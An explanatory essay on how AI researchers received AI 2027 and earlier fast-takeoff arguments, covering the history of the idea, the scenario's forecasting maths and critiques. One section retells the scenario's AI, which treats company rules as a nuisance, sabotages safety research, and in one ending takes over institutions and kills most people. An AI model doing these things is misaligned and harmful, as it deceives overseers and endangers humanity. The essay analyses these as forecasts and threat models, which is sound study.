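# How machine learning researchers received AI 2027 and other scenarios of takeoff through automated AI research

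## Fast takeoff before 2025 and how machine learning researchers saw it

AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. A takeoff that lasts months, or a year or two, counts as fast, while one that lasts thirty years would be slow. In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who had worked at OpenAI, and four co-authors released AI 2027, a scenario of fast takeoff in which AI systems take over the work of AI researchers and so speed up their own development.

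The idea of a fast takeoff is about sixty years older than AI 2027. For much of that time, people commonly pictured it as a single program rewriting its own code, and many people who build machine learning systems (programs that learn from data instead of following hand-written rules) did not believe it.

### The argument of Good and Yudkowsky

The classic statement of fast takeoff is the mathematician I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), which opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Good defined it as a machine that would surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so it could design a better machine than people can, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), which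 reprints the passage, spells out Good's implicit step that the first system builds a second, the second builds a third, and each is better at building systems than the one before.

That repeated process is recursive self-improvement. In a small example, a model finds a cheaper way to train models, its developer uses the method to train a successor, and the successor finds a further saving. The term does not imply an explosion. Forethought applies it even where humans still do almost all the work, and where the gains soon fizzle out.

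Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and theorist of AI risk at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), did most to develop the argument after Good. In a December 2008 blog post, *Recursive Self-Improvement*, he argued that a process good at improving other processes should, once applied to itself, either flatline or "FOOM", his word for a runaway rise. He thought steady progress at a human pace was very unlikely. To illustrate, if a gain of 10 points makes possible a next gain of 5, then 2.5, and so on, the total never reaches 20. If the gains are instead 10, 12, 14.4 and so on, they grow without limit. The pace stays constant only if each gain makes possible another of exactly the same size. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky later named the quantity at issue "returns on cognitive reinvestment" and conceded that hardly anyone had tried to treat Good's thesis formally.

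Neither Good nor Yudkowsky quite held the popular picture of a lone program. Good (1962) remarked that, among machines in close enough communication, it would be "a matter of definition" whether there was one or several. In a passage that a commenter quotes in the LessWrong thread *hard takeoff*, Yudkowsky wrote that the AI would have to do AI theory as human researchers do, and not only rewrite source code. The older argument therefore included automated research from early on, but Yudkowsky treated it as a threshold followed by a discontinuity rather than as a workforce that grows gradually.

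### Chollet's objection

François Chollet, the machine learning researcher who created the neural network library Keras, published the essay "The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion" in November 2017. According to the summary on his website, it argues that the idea of an intelligence explosion misunderstands both what intelligence is and how self-augmenting systems behave. Within days, Yudkowsky replied almost line by line in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

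Chollet argued that intelligence exists only in relation to a body, an upbringing, a culture and a set of problems. He doubted that a human brain in an octopus's body would survive more than a few days, and pointed to children who grow up outside human society and never acquire language. He also cited the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no problem-solving method beats chance across all possible problems. On this view, improving the brain alone would help no more than speeding up the conveyor belt in a factory. He added that people with extraordinary IQs do not gain extraordinary power over the world.

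Yudkowsky answered that the theorem averages over every conceivable world, including worlds without any pattern, whereas the real world is full of regularities that a good learner can exploit. He also pointed out that humans have walked on the Moon without having evolved for it. His favourite counterexample was AlphaGo Zero, which started from nothing and far surpassed the best human Go players after three days of playing against itself. The example carries some weight, but Go has exact rules and an immediate result, and most research has neither. Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, was harsher, calling the essay's use of the theorem "not a promising sign", though he allowed that the essay contained some valuable critiques.

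Chollet's point about feedback has lasted better. He observed that self-improving systems are everywhere: better manufacturing robots make better manufacturing robots, larger empires have more means of expanding, and money makes money. In his view, they do not explode because as one part improves, another becomes the bottleneck. His main example was science, where resources had grown exponentially, yet physics made no more progress between 1950 and 2000 than between 1900 and 1950. As knowledge accumulates, he argued, researchers train for longer and specialise more narrowly. In a later podcast clip, AI Podcast Clips' *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, he granted that people can accelerate any problem-solving process but denied that speeding up one part makes the whole explode.

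In MIRI's reply to Chollet, Yudkowsky argued that the world economy has grown exponentially because people find ways round each bottleneck. This example refutes Chollet's broadest claim, that no complex real-world system grows exponentially, but growth of a few per cent a year is hardly an explosion. Yudkowsky broadly agreed that recent scientific progress had been linear, but he blamed human bureaucracies, which he did not expect to hamper a single unified agent.

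He then offered a thought experiment. If today's researchers had computers a thousand times faster, AI progress might speed up fivefold at most. If instead their brains ran a thousand times faster and their computers stayed the same, progress might still be fifty times faster. These were guesses without data, but they shift the dispute from whether a program can rewrite itself to how much more research gets done when thinking becomes abundant and computing power does not.

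Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, cite Chollet's essay when they write that many researchers reject the notion of an intelligence explosion. They also mention the field's reputation for failing to deliver on massive promises. Researchers never rejected the idea unanimously, and the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff and the roboticist Hans Moravec both wrote equations for an intelligence explosion decades ago. But the argument, as researchers usually encountered it, contained little they could measure, and its best-known advocate worked outside their field.

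### Rebuilding the argument around research labour

Research automation means AI systems doing the AI research and development work that human staff do now. An agent that writes the code for an experiment, runs it and reports which variant performed best has automated a small part of that work. Tom Davidson, an analyst at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), built a quantitative model of takeoff based on research automation. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson (2023) asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. The first part of the full study, *Takeoff speeds report*, says AI can "readily" automate tasks if the necessary engineering and workflow changes would be profitable and an organisation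 that made them a priority could finish within a year.

The model is based on effective compute, the computing power used to train a system, adjusted for the efficiency of its algorithms. Davidson's best guess was that AI able to do every cognitive task would need 10,000 times more effective compute than AI able to do 20% of them. He then simulated how quickly developers would cross that gap as spending rose and AI took over a growing share of the research. The median result, given in the abstract from Open Philanthropy, was three years. In a companion post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, he expected effective compute to grow at least fivefold a year during this period, and possibly a hundredfold. Crossing the gap would take nearly six years at the fivefold rate and two years at the hundredfold rate.

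Davidson's model represents AI's contribution to AI research as a speed-up. Later literature calls this the progress multiplier, meaning how many times faster AI software progress runs with AI help than with human researchers alone. At a multiplier of 2, a year's worth of progress takes six months. Davidson guessed that automating 20% of the cognitive tasks in AI research would speed it up by a factor of about 1.3, and automating 40% by about 1.8. Both guesses are close to the increase in labour per remaining task if researchers spread the hours they save over those tasks, which is 1/0.8, or 1.25 times, at 20% automation and 1/0.6, or about 1.7 times, at 40%. In his simulations, AI's speed-up of AI research shortened takeoff by a factor of roughly 2.5.

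His personal probabilities, conditional on AI reaching full human-level ability by 2100, depended heavily on when he started measuring and how hard he assumed the problem was. He described them as still changing and not robust.

| Time from 20% to 100% automation | Tasks in the whole economy | Tasks in AI research only | Whole economy, with 100,000 times less training compute needed |
|---|---|---|---|
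| Under 1 year | about 25% | about 10% | about 40% |
| Under 3 years | about 50% | about 30% | about 70% |
| Under 10 years | about 80% | about 70% | about 90% |

Takeoff looks faster when measured across the whole economy than within AI research, because AI research would probably be automated early. By the time AI could do a fifth of all cognitive work, it would already be doing more than a fifth of AI research. Both measures start well before AI reaches human-level ability. Davidson's best guess was that going from human-level AI to AI far beyond that level, which is takeoff as defined above, would take less than a year.

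He gave reasons for and against expecting a fast takeoff. Human brains have only about three times as many synapses as chimpanzee brains, which suggests that a modest increase in scale can turn a system with little economic value into one with a great deal. On the other hand, machines have probably taken over more than 80% of the cognitive tasks that people performed in 1700, using methods that were far from able to do the rest. AI might likewise do a fifth of today's work long before it could do all of it.

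Forecasters had often called this kind of gradual acceleration a "slow takeoff". Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who later co-wrote AI 2027, had used the phrase too. In his Astral Codex Ten post *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, he accepted that it was a misnomer because progress can be continuous and still very fast.

Leopold Aschenbrenner brought the argument to a much wider public in June 2024. He had lost his job at OpenAI that April. *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, in The New Atlantis, reports that he then founded an investment fund and released a 165-page essay series, "Situational Awareness". Its chapter *II. From AGI to Superintelligence* argued that automated researchers could probably compress a decade of algorithmic progress into less than a year. He estimated that this would increase effective compute by a factor of 100,000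 or more, another jump as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4. He considered three possible obstacles and judged that none would definitively slow progress: limited computing power for experiments, the continuing need for humans in some tasks, and the growing difficulty of finding better algorithms. His conclusion, which rested on how he weighed these obstacles, was firmer than that of Davidson, who had offered ranges and a model that readers could rerun with other inputs.

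In this form the argument no longer depends on a single system or one decisive insight. Davidson's human-level AI may be one program or many working together, and thousands of small improvements to algorithms, data and code would be enough. Chollet's point about environment is also weaker against this version, because an automated researcher would work inside a company that already has the computers, data, tools and colleagues it needs.

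A fast takeoff still depends on rapid feedback. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) concentrate on software for this reason. A developer can use an improved system for research almost at once, while better chips require years of manufacturing and construction. Even in software, a large training run can last three months or more. Four three-month rounds fit in a year, and a doubling in each gives a sixteenfold gain. Forethought shows mathematically that if rounds stay the same length, growth can be extremely fast but cannot become infinite at a finite date, however large the gain per round becomes. That would require the rounds to shrink towards zero.

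A fast takeoff also requires the bottlenecks to be weak. Chan and colleagues list diminishing returns to research, limits on computing power and data, tasks that resist automation, and processes that simply take time. Most of these resemble Chollet's objections. Researchers can now try to measure each bottleneck, but they disagree about how large each one is.

Time horizon, a measure of AI ability used by METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, also became central to these disputes. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that an AI completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. A system with a 50% time horizon of one hour succeeds at about half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour. The AI itself may need only minutes, and a one-hour horizon does not mean that it can work unattended for an hour on whatever it is given. The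 measure appeals to forecasters because research projects are long, so a lengthening horizon looks like progress towards automating research.

### Who counts as a machine learning researcher

A machine learning researcher is someone who builds, studies or publishes on learning systems at a university or company. This includes Chollet but not Yudkowsky, Davidson or Alexander. Aschenbrenner is a borderline case because he worked on AI safety at OpenAI before becoming an investor.

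The distinction matters because a fairly small circle produced much of the rebuilt argument and also reviewed it. In the acknowledgements to the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson thanks Yudkowsky, Aschenbrenner, Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, another forecaster who later co-wrote AI 2027, along with some two dozen others. Kokotajlo also wrote most of the companion post's description of the model. Neither approval from these people nor dismissal by an economist or a journalist is good evidence of whether the field had changed its mind. Researchers' employers matter too, because staff at frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general models, see systems that outsiders have not seen, and many of them stand to gain financially if those systems succeed.

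Even studies of researchers are loose about who counts as one. Field and colleagues found 182 people through papers on the subject, conference workshops and personal recommendations, invited them all, and interviewed the 25 who agreed. Eleven of the 25 were current or former research scientists at frontier labs, and the rest included a startup founder and a forecasting researcher.

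## How AI 2027 gets from coding agents to superintelligence

Most of the five people who wrote AI 2027 were forecasters or policy researchers. AI Futures Project's *About Us* gives their backgrounds. Kokotajlo, the lead author, had worked on governance and scenario planning at OpenAI. Lifland ranked first on the all-time leaderboard of a RAND forecasting programme. He had also co-created TextAttack, a tool for finding inputs that fool language models, which makes him the closest of the five to a machine learning researcher. Thomas Larsen had done AI safety research at MIRI and founded the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy organisation. Romeo Dean was a computer science student at Harvard who specialised in forecasting AI chip supply. Alexander rewrote the others' drafts to make them more engaging.

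AI 2027 grew out of "What 2026 Looks Like", a year-by-year forecast that Kokotajlo published in August 2021. In it, he correctly predicted models that reason in written steps, American export controls on AI chips and training runs costing $100 million. Alexander recalls in *Introducing AI 2027* that OpenAI hired Kokotajlo about a year later, and that he never published the sequel he had promised while he worked there. Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and then founded the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit, to produce it.

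The authors wrote AI 2027 one period at a time, asking at each point what would happen next, and several times they discarded the result and started again. They ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which groups simulated the arrival of human-level AI, and took comments from more than 100 people. The reviewers who agreed to be named commented on a draft but did not necessarily agree with it. They include the machine learning researchers Yoshua Bengio and Neel Nanda, and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and well-known critic of large language models.

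Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) say that *AI 2027* aims for "predictive accuracy" and recommends nothing. In a November 2025 note, they explained that 2027 had been their most likely year for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning roughly human-level AI, and that their median estimates were somewhat later. The median can be later than the most likely year because AGI could arrive much further after 2027 than before it. A forecaster might give 2027 a higher probability than any other single year and still think AGI is more likely than not to come after 2030.

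The scenario is set in 2027 partly because of when it was written. In the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026), Lifland said that 2027 was close to Kokotajlo's median when the writing began, but that the median had moved later by the time they published. Lifland's own median for broadly superhuman AI was then around 2031. Setting the story a year or two later would have required a lot of rewriting. He also said that the authors tried to choose the most likely option on the large questions, and filled in details they knew were individually unlikely. Their tabletop exercise starts in April 2027 of the scenario, before almost all of the takeoff, because, according to the AI Futures Project, nothing after that point feels close to a robust prediction.

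### The story up to December 2027

The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company whose rivals are three to nine months behind. In mid-2025 its coding agents sometimes save users days of work but can also fail absurdly. OpenBrain then focuses on models that can help with AI research, because automating more of its own research can help it move faster than its competitors. By early 2026 a model called Agent-1 has sped up algorithmic progress by 50%, a progress multiplier of 1.5.

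In January 2027, Agent-2 triples the pace. It is almost as good as the best human experts at designing and implementing experiments. Its research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments and ideas to try, is much weaker, matching that of an OpenBrain scientist at the 25th percentile. China steals a copy in February, which tightens the race between the two countries.

In March, thousands of copies of Agent-2 help OpenBrain make two advances. One lets a model carry its intermediate thoughts forward in a form much richer than text. The other is a more efficient way of learning from the results of long, expensive attempts at a problem. The result is Agent-3, a superhuman coder, meaning an AI that can do any coding task that the company's best engineer can, but much faster and cheaply enough to run in large numbers. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies, equivalent to 50,000 of the best human coders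 working at 30 times normal speed.

Yet this enormous workforce makes algorithmic progress only four times faster. Writing code was one of several things that slowed research, and the company still has to choose experiments and wait for them to run. Kokotajlo and colleagues attribute about half of past AI progress to greater computing power, which automated coders do not supply, so overall progress in the scenario only roughly doubles in speed.

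OpenBrain next trains Agent-3 on its weak points by giving large groups of copies a research problem and a few hundred chips, then scoring what they find. By June, most of the human staff can no longer contribute usefully. By August, the multiplier is 25. Agent-4 follows in September, and a single copy of it is better at AI research than any human. With 300,000 copies thinking at about 50 times human speed, OpenBrain makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress each week. Computing power for experiments is now the main constraint. Superintelligence, an AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task, arrives in December.

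### How a multiplier turns years into months

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) gives the numbers behind the last nine months of the story. It places two milestones between the superhuman coder and superintelligence. The first, a superhuman AI researcher, does the whole job of the best human researcher, including choosing experiments, but faster and in many copies. The second, a superintelligent AI researcher, is twice as far ahead of the best human researcher as the company's best researcher is ahead of its median one, measured in doublings of the value of their work.

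| Milestone | Date in the story | Median forecast (80% range) | Progress multiplier | Human-only time to the next milestone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 | March 2027 (assumed) | 5 | 4 years, with a 15% chance of none |
| Superhuman AI researcher | August 2027 | July 2027 (March 2027 to March 2028) | 25 | 19 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 | November 2027 (May 2027 to 2034) | 250 | 95 years |
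| Superintelligence | December 2027 | April 2028 (June 2027 to after 2100) | 2,000 | – |

Some of these figures differ from those in the story, where the superhuman coder has a multiplier of 4 and Agent-4 has one of about 50. Lifland told AXRP that the takeoff forecast came late in the project. It influenced the spacing of the milestones, but mostly it explained the authors' reasoning after the fact.

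The human-only time is how long OpenBrain's existing staff would need to reach the next milestone if they had just built a superhuman coder but could not use it for research, and got no new colleagues or additional chips. The three central estimates add up to 118 years. This total is not a forecast of how long superintelligence would take without automated research, because real companies keep hiring and buying chips.

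Take the 19 years between the superhuman AI researcher and the superintelligent one. At a constant multiplier of 25, the AI systems would do this work in 19/25 of a year, or about nine months. At a constant 250 they would need four weeks. The multiplier actually climbs from 25 to 250 on the way, and Kokotajlo and Lifland have it climb exponentially, so that it grows by the same ratio over each equal stretch of the work. The time required is then

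19/25 × (1 − 1/10) / ln 10 ≈ 0.30 years,

or about three and a half months, which agrees with the median from their simulation. The average speed over the whole stretch is about 64 times that of the human staff. The same calculation turns the next 95 years, during which the multiplier rises from 250 to 2,000, into about two months.

Dividing this way is valid only because both sides of the comparison start from the same point. Later discoveries are harder, and AI 2027 counts that difficulty in the human-only years, not in the multiplier.

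The medians for the three steps are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.16 years, which add up to about nine months, as in the story. The median for all three steps together is longer, at roughly a year, because a step could take decades more than its median but only a few months less. The 80% range for superintelligence extends past 2100, so Kokotajlo and Lifland gave real weight to a slow takeoff, though the story itself gives little sign of this.

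### Where the gaps and multipliers come from

AI 2027 considers four cases for the gap between the superhuman coder and the superhuman researcher, and gives each a probability that doesn't come from data. It gives a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder would already be good enough at research. It gives a 25% chance that the coder would need only new training exercises, which human engineers could build in about two years, and a 30% chance that it would need exercises that also use much more computing power, which would take about five years. The remaining 30% is for the possibility that some basic scientific problem stands in the way. AI 2027 estimates about five years for that case too, reasoning from the past decade of game-playing systems that such obstacles take years, but not decades, to overcome.

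Kokotajlo and Lifland derive the 19 years from two guesses. The first is that the company will have accumulated about 10 years' worth of research, at its 2025 pace, when an AI first matches its median researcher. The second is that human staff would need another 5 years to get from there to a superhuman researcher, which raises the total from 10 to 15, a factor of 1.5. The jump from a superhuman to a superintelligent researcher is defined as twice as large, so the total must grow by a factor of 1.5 twice more, from 15 to 33.75, an increase of about 19 years.

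If the second guess is 10 years instead of 5, the total doubles from 10 to 20 and must then double twice more, to 80, so the gap becomes 60 years. Doubling this one uncertain input triples the gap. The authors' 80% range for the input is 1 to 25 years, so their range for the gap runs from 2.3 to 380 years. For the final gap, to superintelligence, they assume about one and a half more jumps of the same size, and the range reaches a million years. They say the top end is probably too high.

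These inputs also imply high returns to research effort. Researchers usually call this quantity *r*, the number of times software doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. If *r* is above 1, fully automated research accelerates. Kokotajlo and Lifland arrive at about 4, while Davidson's best guess was 2 in 2022 and later 1.2. Kokotajlo and Lifland explain that Davidson mainly measured how much less computing power a new algorithm needs to match an old system, whereas they give more weight to abilities that older methods might never reach with any amount of computing power. Such abilities matter, but they are much harder to measure than savings in computing power.

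The multipliers come partly from surveys and partly from guesses. For the superhuman coder, AI 2027 assumes that coding itself would go about 100 times faster, then considers what a research team could do with that speed. The team could concentrate its chips on the most promising project (a gain of 1.5 to 3 times), run smaller experiments (1.2 to 2), waste fewer experiments on bugs (1.2 to 2) and design more elaborate ones (1.1 to 1.5). AI 2027 subtracts a little because copies of one AI share the same blind spots. The product is 5.8, which it rounds down to 5 and calls "just a guess".

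The same kind of list gave a multiplier of 417 for the superhuman researcher. AI 2027 treated this as too high and used surveys instead. Its new estimate started with staff who work 30 times faster but have no additional chips, so they have a thirtieth of the computing power for each hour of their own time. In a poll of six AI safety researchers, the median answer was that a tenfold cut in computing power would slow their work to 60% of its current pace. AI 2027 lowered this to 40% for frontier labs, whose work depends more on large experiments, and extended it to 22% for a thirtyfold cut. Multiplying the 30-fold speedup by 22% gives about 7. AI 2027 then multiplied by 3 for having 30 times as many workers and by 2.5 for making every worker as good as the best, and roughly halved the result for lack of diversity, which gives 26.

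Interviews in March 2024 with five current or former employees of frontier labs led to a similar figure. The five estimated how much faster overall AI progress would go with 30 copies of each colleague working at 30 times normal speed. Their answers ranged from 1.5 to 20 and averaged about 5. The authors doubled this to convert overall progress into software progress and multiplied by 2.5 for the quality of the best researchers, which gave 24, and then settled on 25. The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because both calculations use the same factor of 2.5, which comes from eight of the authors' friends who work or have worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

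The jump from 25 to 250 relies on estimates from the same eight people. Their median estimate was that a company staffed entirely by researchers with the best research taste would progress 3.25 times faster than one whose researchers had median taste. Two jumps of that size multiply to about 10. This assumes that better taste keeps speeding up research at the same rate well beyond the level of the best humans, for which there is no direct evidence. Whether such multipliers are possible became one of the main disputes about the scenario.

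Lifland told AXRP that the human-only years were the weakest part of the method, because it is hard even to know how to ask people about them. The authors also commissioned independent estimates from FutureSearch, a forecasting company. Its forecasters expected the step from superhuman coder to superhuman researcher to take 0.55 years and the next step one year, compared with 0.3 years each for Kokotajlo and Lifland. Those times are still fast by the definition used here, though only three or four people made each estimate.

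### Dating the superhuman coder

The takeoff forecast starts by assuming that a superhuman coder exists in March 2027. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) uses two methods to estimate when one would actually arrive. Nikola Jurkovic, a forecaster, was not one of the scenario's five authors.

One forecasting method extends the trend in METR's time horizons. The AI Futures Project wrote in *Beyond The Last Horizon* that "a nice straight line is a great place for a forecast to start". In March 2025 the best public model had an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes, and Lifland and Jurkovic estimated that the horizon was doubling every four and a half months. Jurkovic's median estimate of the horizon a superhuman coder needs was a month and a half of working time, while Lifland's was ten years.

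Going from 15 minutes to a month and a half takes about ten doublings. At a steady pace, that would take 45 months, until the end of 2028. Going from 15 minutes to ten years takes about 16 doublings, which would last until 2031. A 2027 date therefore requires the trend to speed up. The forecasters assumed that AI assistance would accelerate research along the way, and they gave a 40% to 45% probability to a faster curve, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. Critics later found faults in how the model handled this acceleration.

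The other method, benchmarks and gaps, starts from RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research engineering tasks. A curve fitted to past scores suggested that AI systems would match the best humans on it in 2026. A system could do that and still be far from replacing an engineer, so the forecasters listed the remaining gaps and estimated how many months each would take to close at the 2024 rate of progress. Lifland allowed 18 months for longer tasks, 3 for large codebases, 6 for working without ready-made tests, about 3 for handling several projects at once and specialised knowledge together, 7 for cost and speed, and 5.5 for anything he had overlooked. His estimates add up to about 42 months, and FutureSearch's to about 75, before any speed-up from AI assistance.

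In the LessWrong thread *Comments on AI 2027*, a reader objected that this way of forecasting has a poor record, because people discover more gaps once AI systems have crossed the ones they listed. Lifland allowed 5.5 months for such unforeseen gaps, and FutureSearch allowed almost 15 months.

| Median date for a superhuman coder, April 2025 (80% range) | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
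| Time-horizon extension | 2027 (2025 to 2039) | 2027 (2025 to 2033) | – |
| Benchmarks and gaps | 2028 (2025 to after 2050) | 2027 (2025 to 2044) | 2032 (2026 to after 2050) |
| All things considered | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) | 2028 (2026 to 2040) | 2033 (2027 to after 2050) |

The bottom row includes influences that the models leave out. FutureSearch's forecasters wrote in *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027* that they had added about a year, mainly because governments might intervene and labs might stumble or not put automated coding first. With these influences included, none of Lifland, Jurkovic and FutureSearch had a median of 2027. The AI Futures Project's successor model, *AI Futures Model* (December 2025), put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the original model did. That month, the project also added a disclaimer to both the timelines and the takeoff forecasts,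 saying that each relies substantially on intuitive judgement.

### Three claims that can come apart

AI 2027 predicts when AI will automate coding and how fast AI will improve afterwards. It also predicts that the resulting systems will be misaligned, meaning that they will have goals their developers did not intend. A person can consistently accept one of these predictions without the others, though they are easy to conflate because the story presents them as one chain of events. For example, someone could expect automated coding in 2027 and then a decade of slow progress, because experiments still need chips and time, while someone else could expect automated coding in 2040 and superintelligence a few months later.

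The forecast speed of the takeoff depends partly on when AI automates coding. Lifland argues that if this happens soon, it will have taken relatively little additional computing power and few new algorithms, which suggests that the remaining steps won't need much of either. If it happens late, every step probably needs more of both. The takeoff forecast applies only to a superhuman coder that arrives in March 2027, so a reader who expects one in 2035 cannot assume that the same nine months would apply.

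AI 2027 argues for misalignment separately from its argument for rapid progress. In the story, OpenBrain trains Agent-4 mostly to succeed at difficult tasks. Outside a narrow area where the company can check the answers, training rewards claims that only look honest as much as claims that are honest. Agent-4 ends up pursuing success and further AI progress, and treating the company's rules as a nuisance. This argument is about what training produces, so it would apply to a system built over twenty years as well as to one built over nine months. Speed makes the danger worse in the story because it leaves people little time to notice and correct the problem.

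Researchers at OpenBrain see signs that the AI systems are sabotaging safety research, and someone leaks the evidence to the New York Times. With China only months behind, a committee of company and government officials votes on whether to slow down, and AI 2027 has a separate ending for each outcome.

If the race continues, the misaligned systems build successors that share their goals, and gradually come to run companies, government and the military economy. In 2028, the United States and China make a peace deal that their AI systems have designed to serve the systems' own interests. In 2030, once robots can keep the economy running without people, the systems kill almost everyone with a biological weapon.

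If the committee slows down, OpenBrain spends a few months switching to a safer way of building AI. The takeoff then continues at about the same speed, but in this ending the American systems are aligned and people survive. The authors did not present this as a dependable plan. Lifland said they had tried to write a version in which solving alignment took longer than two or three months, but could not find one with geopolitics they believed.

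## What researchers said about AI 2027 in its first months

AI 2027 appeared on 3 April 2025. Kokotajlo and colleagues reported in a round-up of the reactions that, within weeks, almost a million people had visited its website and they had given talks at Harvard, the Federation of American Scientists and OpenAI. Much of the commentary came from journalists, podcasters, bloggers and policy writers. The machine learning researchers who commented often recommended reading the scenario, or rejected it, without saying whether they thought automated research could cause a fast takeoff.

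### Praise, dismissal and doubts about the dates

Yoshua Bengio, a machine learning researcher at the Université de Montréal and Turing Award winner, gave AI 2027 its most prominent endorsement. He had commented on a draft, and Kokotajlo and colleagues quoted him on their website: "I highly recommend reading this scenario-type prediction". He added that nobody has a crystal ball, but that such writing can help people notice important questions and see what emerging risks might lead to. He did not say in the recommendation whether he expected superhuman coders in 2027, or superintelligence nine months later.

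The talk at OpenAI is even weaker evidence. It suggests that some people at a frontier lab wanted to hear the argument, or at least to hear from a former colleague, but we can't infer from it how many of them believed the argument.

Ali Farhadi, a computer vision researcher who runs the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, reviewed the scenario and said that he was all for forecasts, but that this one "doesn't seem to be grounded in scientific evidence" or in the way AI is really evolving. His comments appeared in a New York Times column that also ran in The Star as *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025). The criticism applies more to the takeoff multipliers than to the coding forecast, which at least starts from METR's measurements.

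Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University who studies common-sense reasoning, objected to a narrower claim. AI 2027 predicted in passing that AI systems would have PhD-level knowledge of every field by the end of 2025. In a passage that Marcus quotes in *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, Davis wrote that people who make such predictions often seem to have no idea what expert knowledge consists of in any field "except, possibly, computer science". But computer science is the field that matters most for automating AI research. An AI system could speed up that research while knowing much less than a specialist about medieval history or organic chemistry.

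Some sympathetic readers accepted the scenario's mechanism, takeoff through automated AI research, but expected it to take longer. A review in Inference Magazine agreed that AI research would eventually be automatable and that progress would then be very quick, though not as quick as the authors expected. Max Harms, who works on AI alignment at MIRI, went through the scenario month by month in MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*. He praised its emphasis on recursive self-improvement and thought the progress multiplier should become a standard concept, but he expected bottlenecks to slow progress more. A fourfold speed-up of algorithmic progress in March 2027 seemed slightly too high to him, and September 2027 seemed too early for Agent-4. He considered 2028 the most likely year for humans to lose control. MIRI had been arguing for fast takeoff long before 2025, so his agreement doesn't show that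 the case for research automation had persuaded anyone new.

In *you can ignore that ai 2027 forecast*, an employee of a company that builds large language models called the story "sensational, whacky stuff", but granted that it was at least somewhat readable.

The authors also invited sceptics to bet against them, and had confirmed two bets by the time of their round-up. Diego Basch, a software entrepreneur, bet $100 at even odds that no superhuman coder would exist by the end of 2028. Lifland's own median was 2030, so this bet reflects little disagreement. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher at Charles University in Prague, bet $800 against the authors' $100 that AI 2027 would turn out less accurate than Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast, so he profits on average only if his chance of winning is above 89%. The team member who wrote the round-up complained that they were "basically giving money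 away to Jan".

### Marcus on the trouble with a single story

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who had read a little of AI 2027 in draft, published a long critique of it in spring 2025. He praised the authors' aim of getting people to prepare for advanced AI but called the scenario a work of fiction. His main complaint was that it described one vivid future without estimating how likely that future was compared with others.

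Marcus was reminded of an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. After reading about a politically active woman called Linda, many people judged it more probable that she was a feminist bank teller than that she was a bank teller. That cannot be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Adding detail makes a story easier to picture and believe, even though it makes the story less probable.

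Marcus then illustrated the problem by supposing that the story needs eight independent events and giving each a 5% chance, a figure he called generous. The chance of all eight happening would be 0.05^8, or about 1 in 26 billion.

The result depends almost entirely on the probability assigned to each step. At 50% per step the chance of all eight is about 0.4%, and at 80% it is about 17%. The steps are also not independent, because AI systems that became very good at AI research would make several of the later breakthroughs more likely, which is the mechanism the scenario describes. The calculation also gives only the chance of the complete story, including its ending. A fast takeoff could happen without those particular breakthroughs, the theft by China or the extinction of humanity.

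Marcus had a better argument for expecting later dates. Each stage of the scenario depends on the one before it, so if reliable research agents arrive two years late, everything that depends on them is delayed too. He pointed to the field's long record of missed deadlines, such as the 2012 prediction that everyone would have driverless cars by 2017. Harms, on the other side of the debate, made nearly the same point. He noted that a scenario built by repeatedly choosing the most plausible next step leaves out wars, tariffs and new laws, which can delay a project more than a lucky breakthrough can speed it up.

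The authors accepted much of this. A reader who goes by Yitzi wrote an alternative scenario in which a stock market crash, a conflict over Taiwan and public protest delay the intelligence explosion into the next decade. Kokotajlo and colleagues replied that if three shocks like these each have a 30% chance, a story made of the most likely events would include none of them, even though at least one will probably happen. If the shocks are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. The possibility of such delays is one reason their median dates were later than 2027.

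Marcus was too harsh in writing that AI 2027 gave no probabilities for alternatives, since its supplementary forecasts give wide ranges. He called the timelines forecast thoughtful and accepted that it made a decent case that superhuman coding could arrive by 2027. But he was right that little of the forecasts' uncertainty comes through in the story. Kokotajlo told Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, that AI 2027 was "just one of many possible futures", and that with infinite time the team would have portrayed a spread of them.

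The scenario's introduction offers another defence, that concrete predictions let people work out years later who was right. This holds for some of its claims, such as the prediction that only 4% of Americans would name AI as the country's most important problem in Gallup's 2027 poll. *My AI Predictions for 2027*, a post on LessWrong, responded with rival predictions that models will still reason in text, will stay on task without supervision for much longer than before, and will produce important scientific breakthroughs only by accident.

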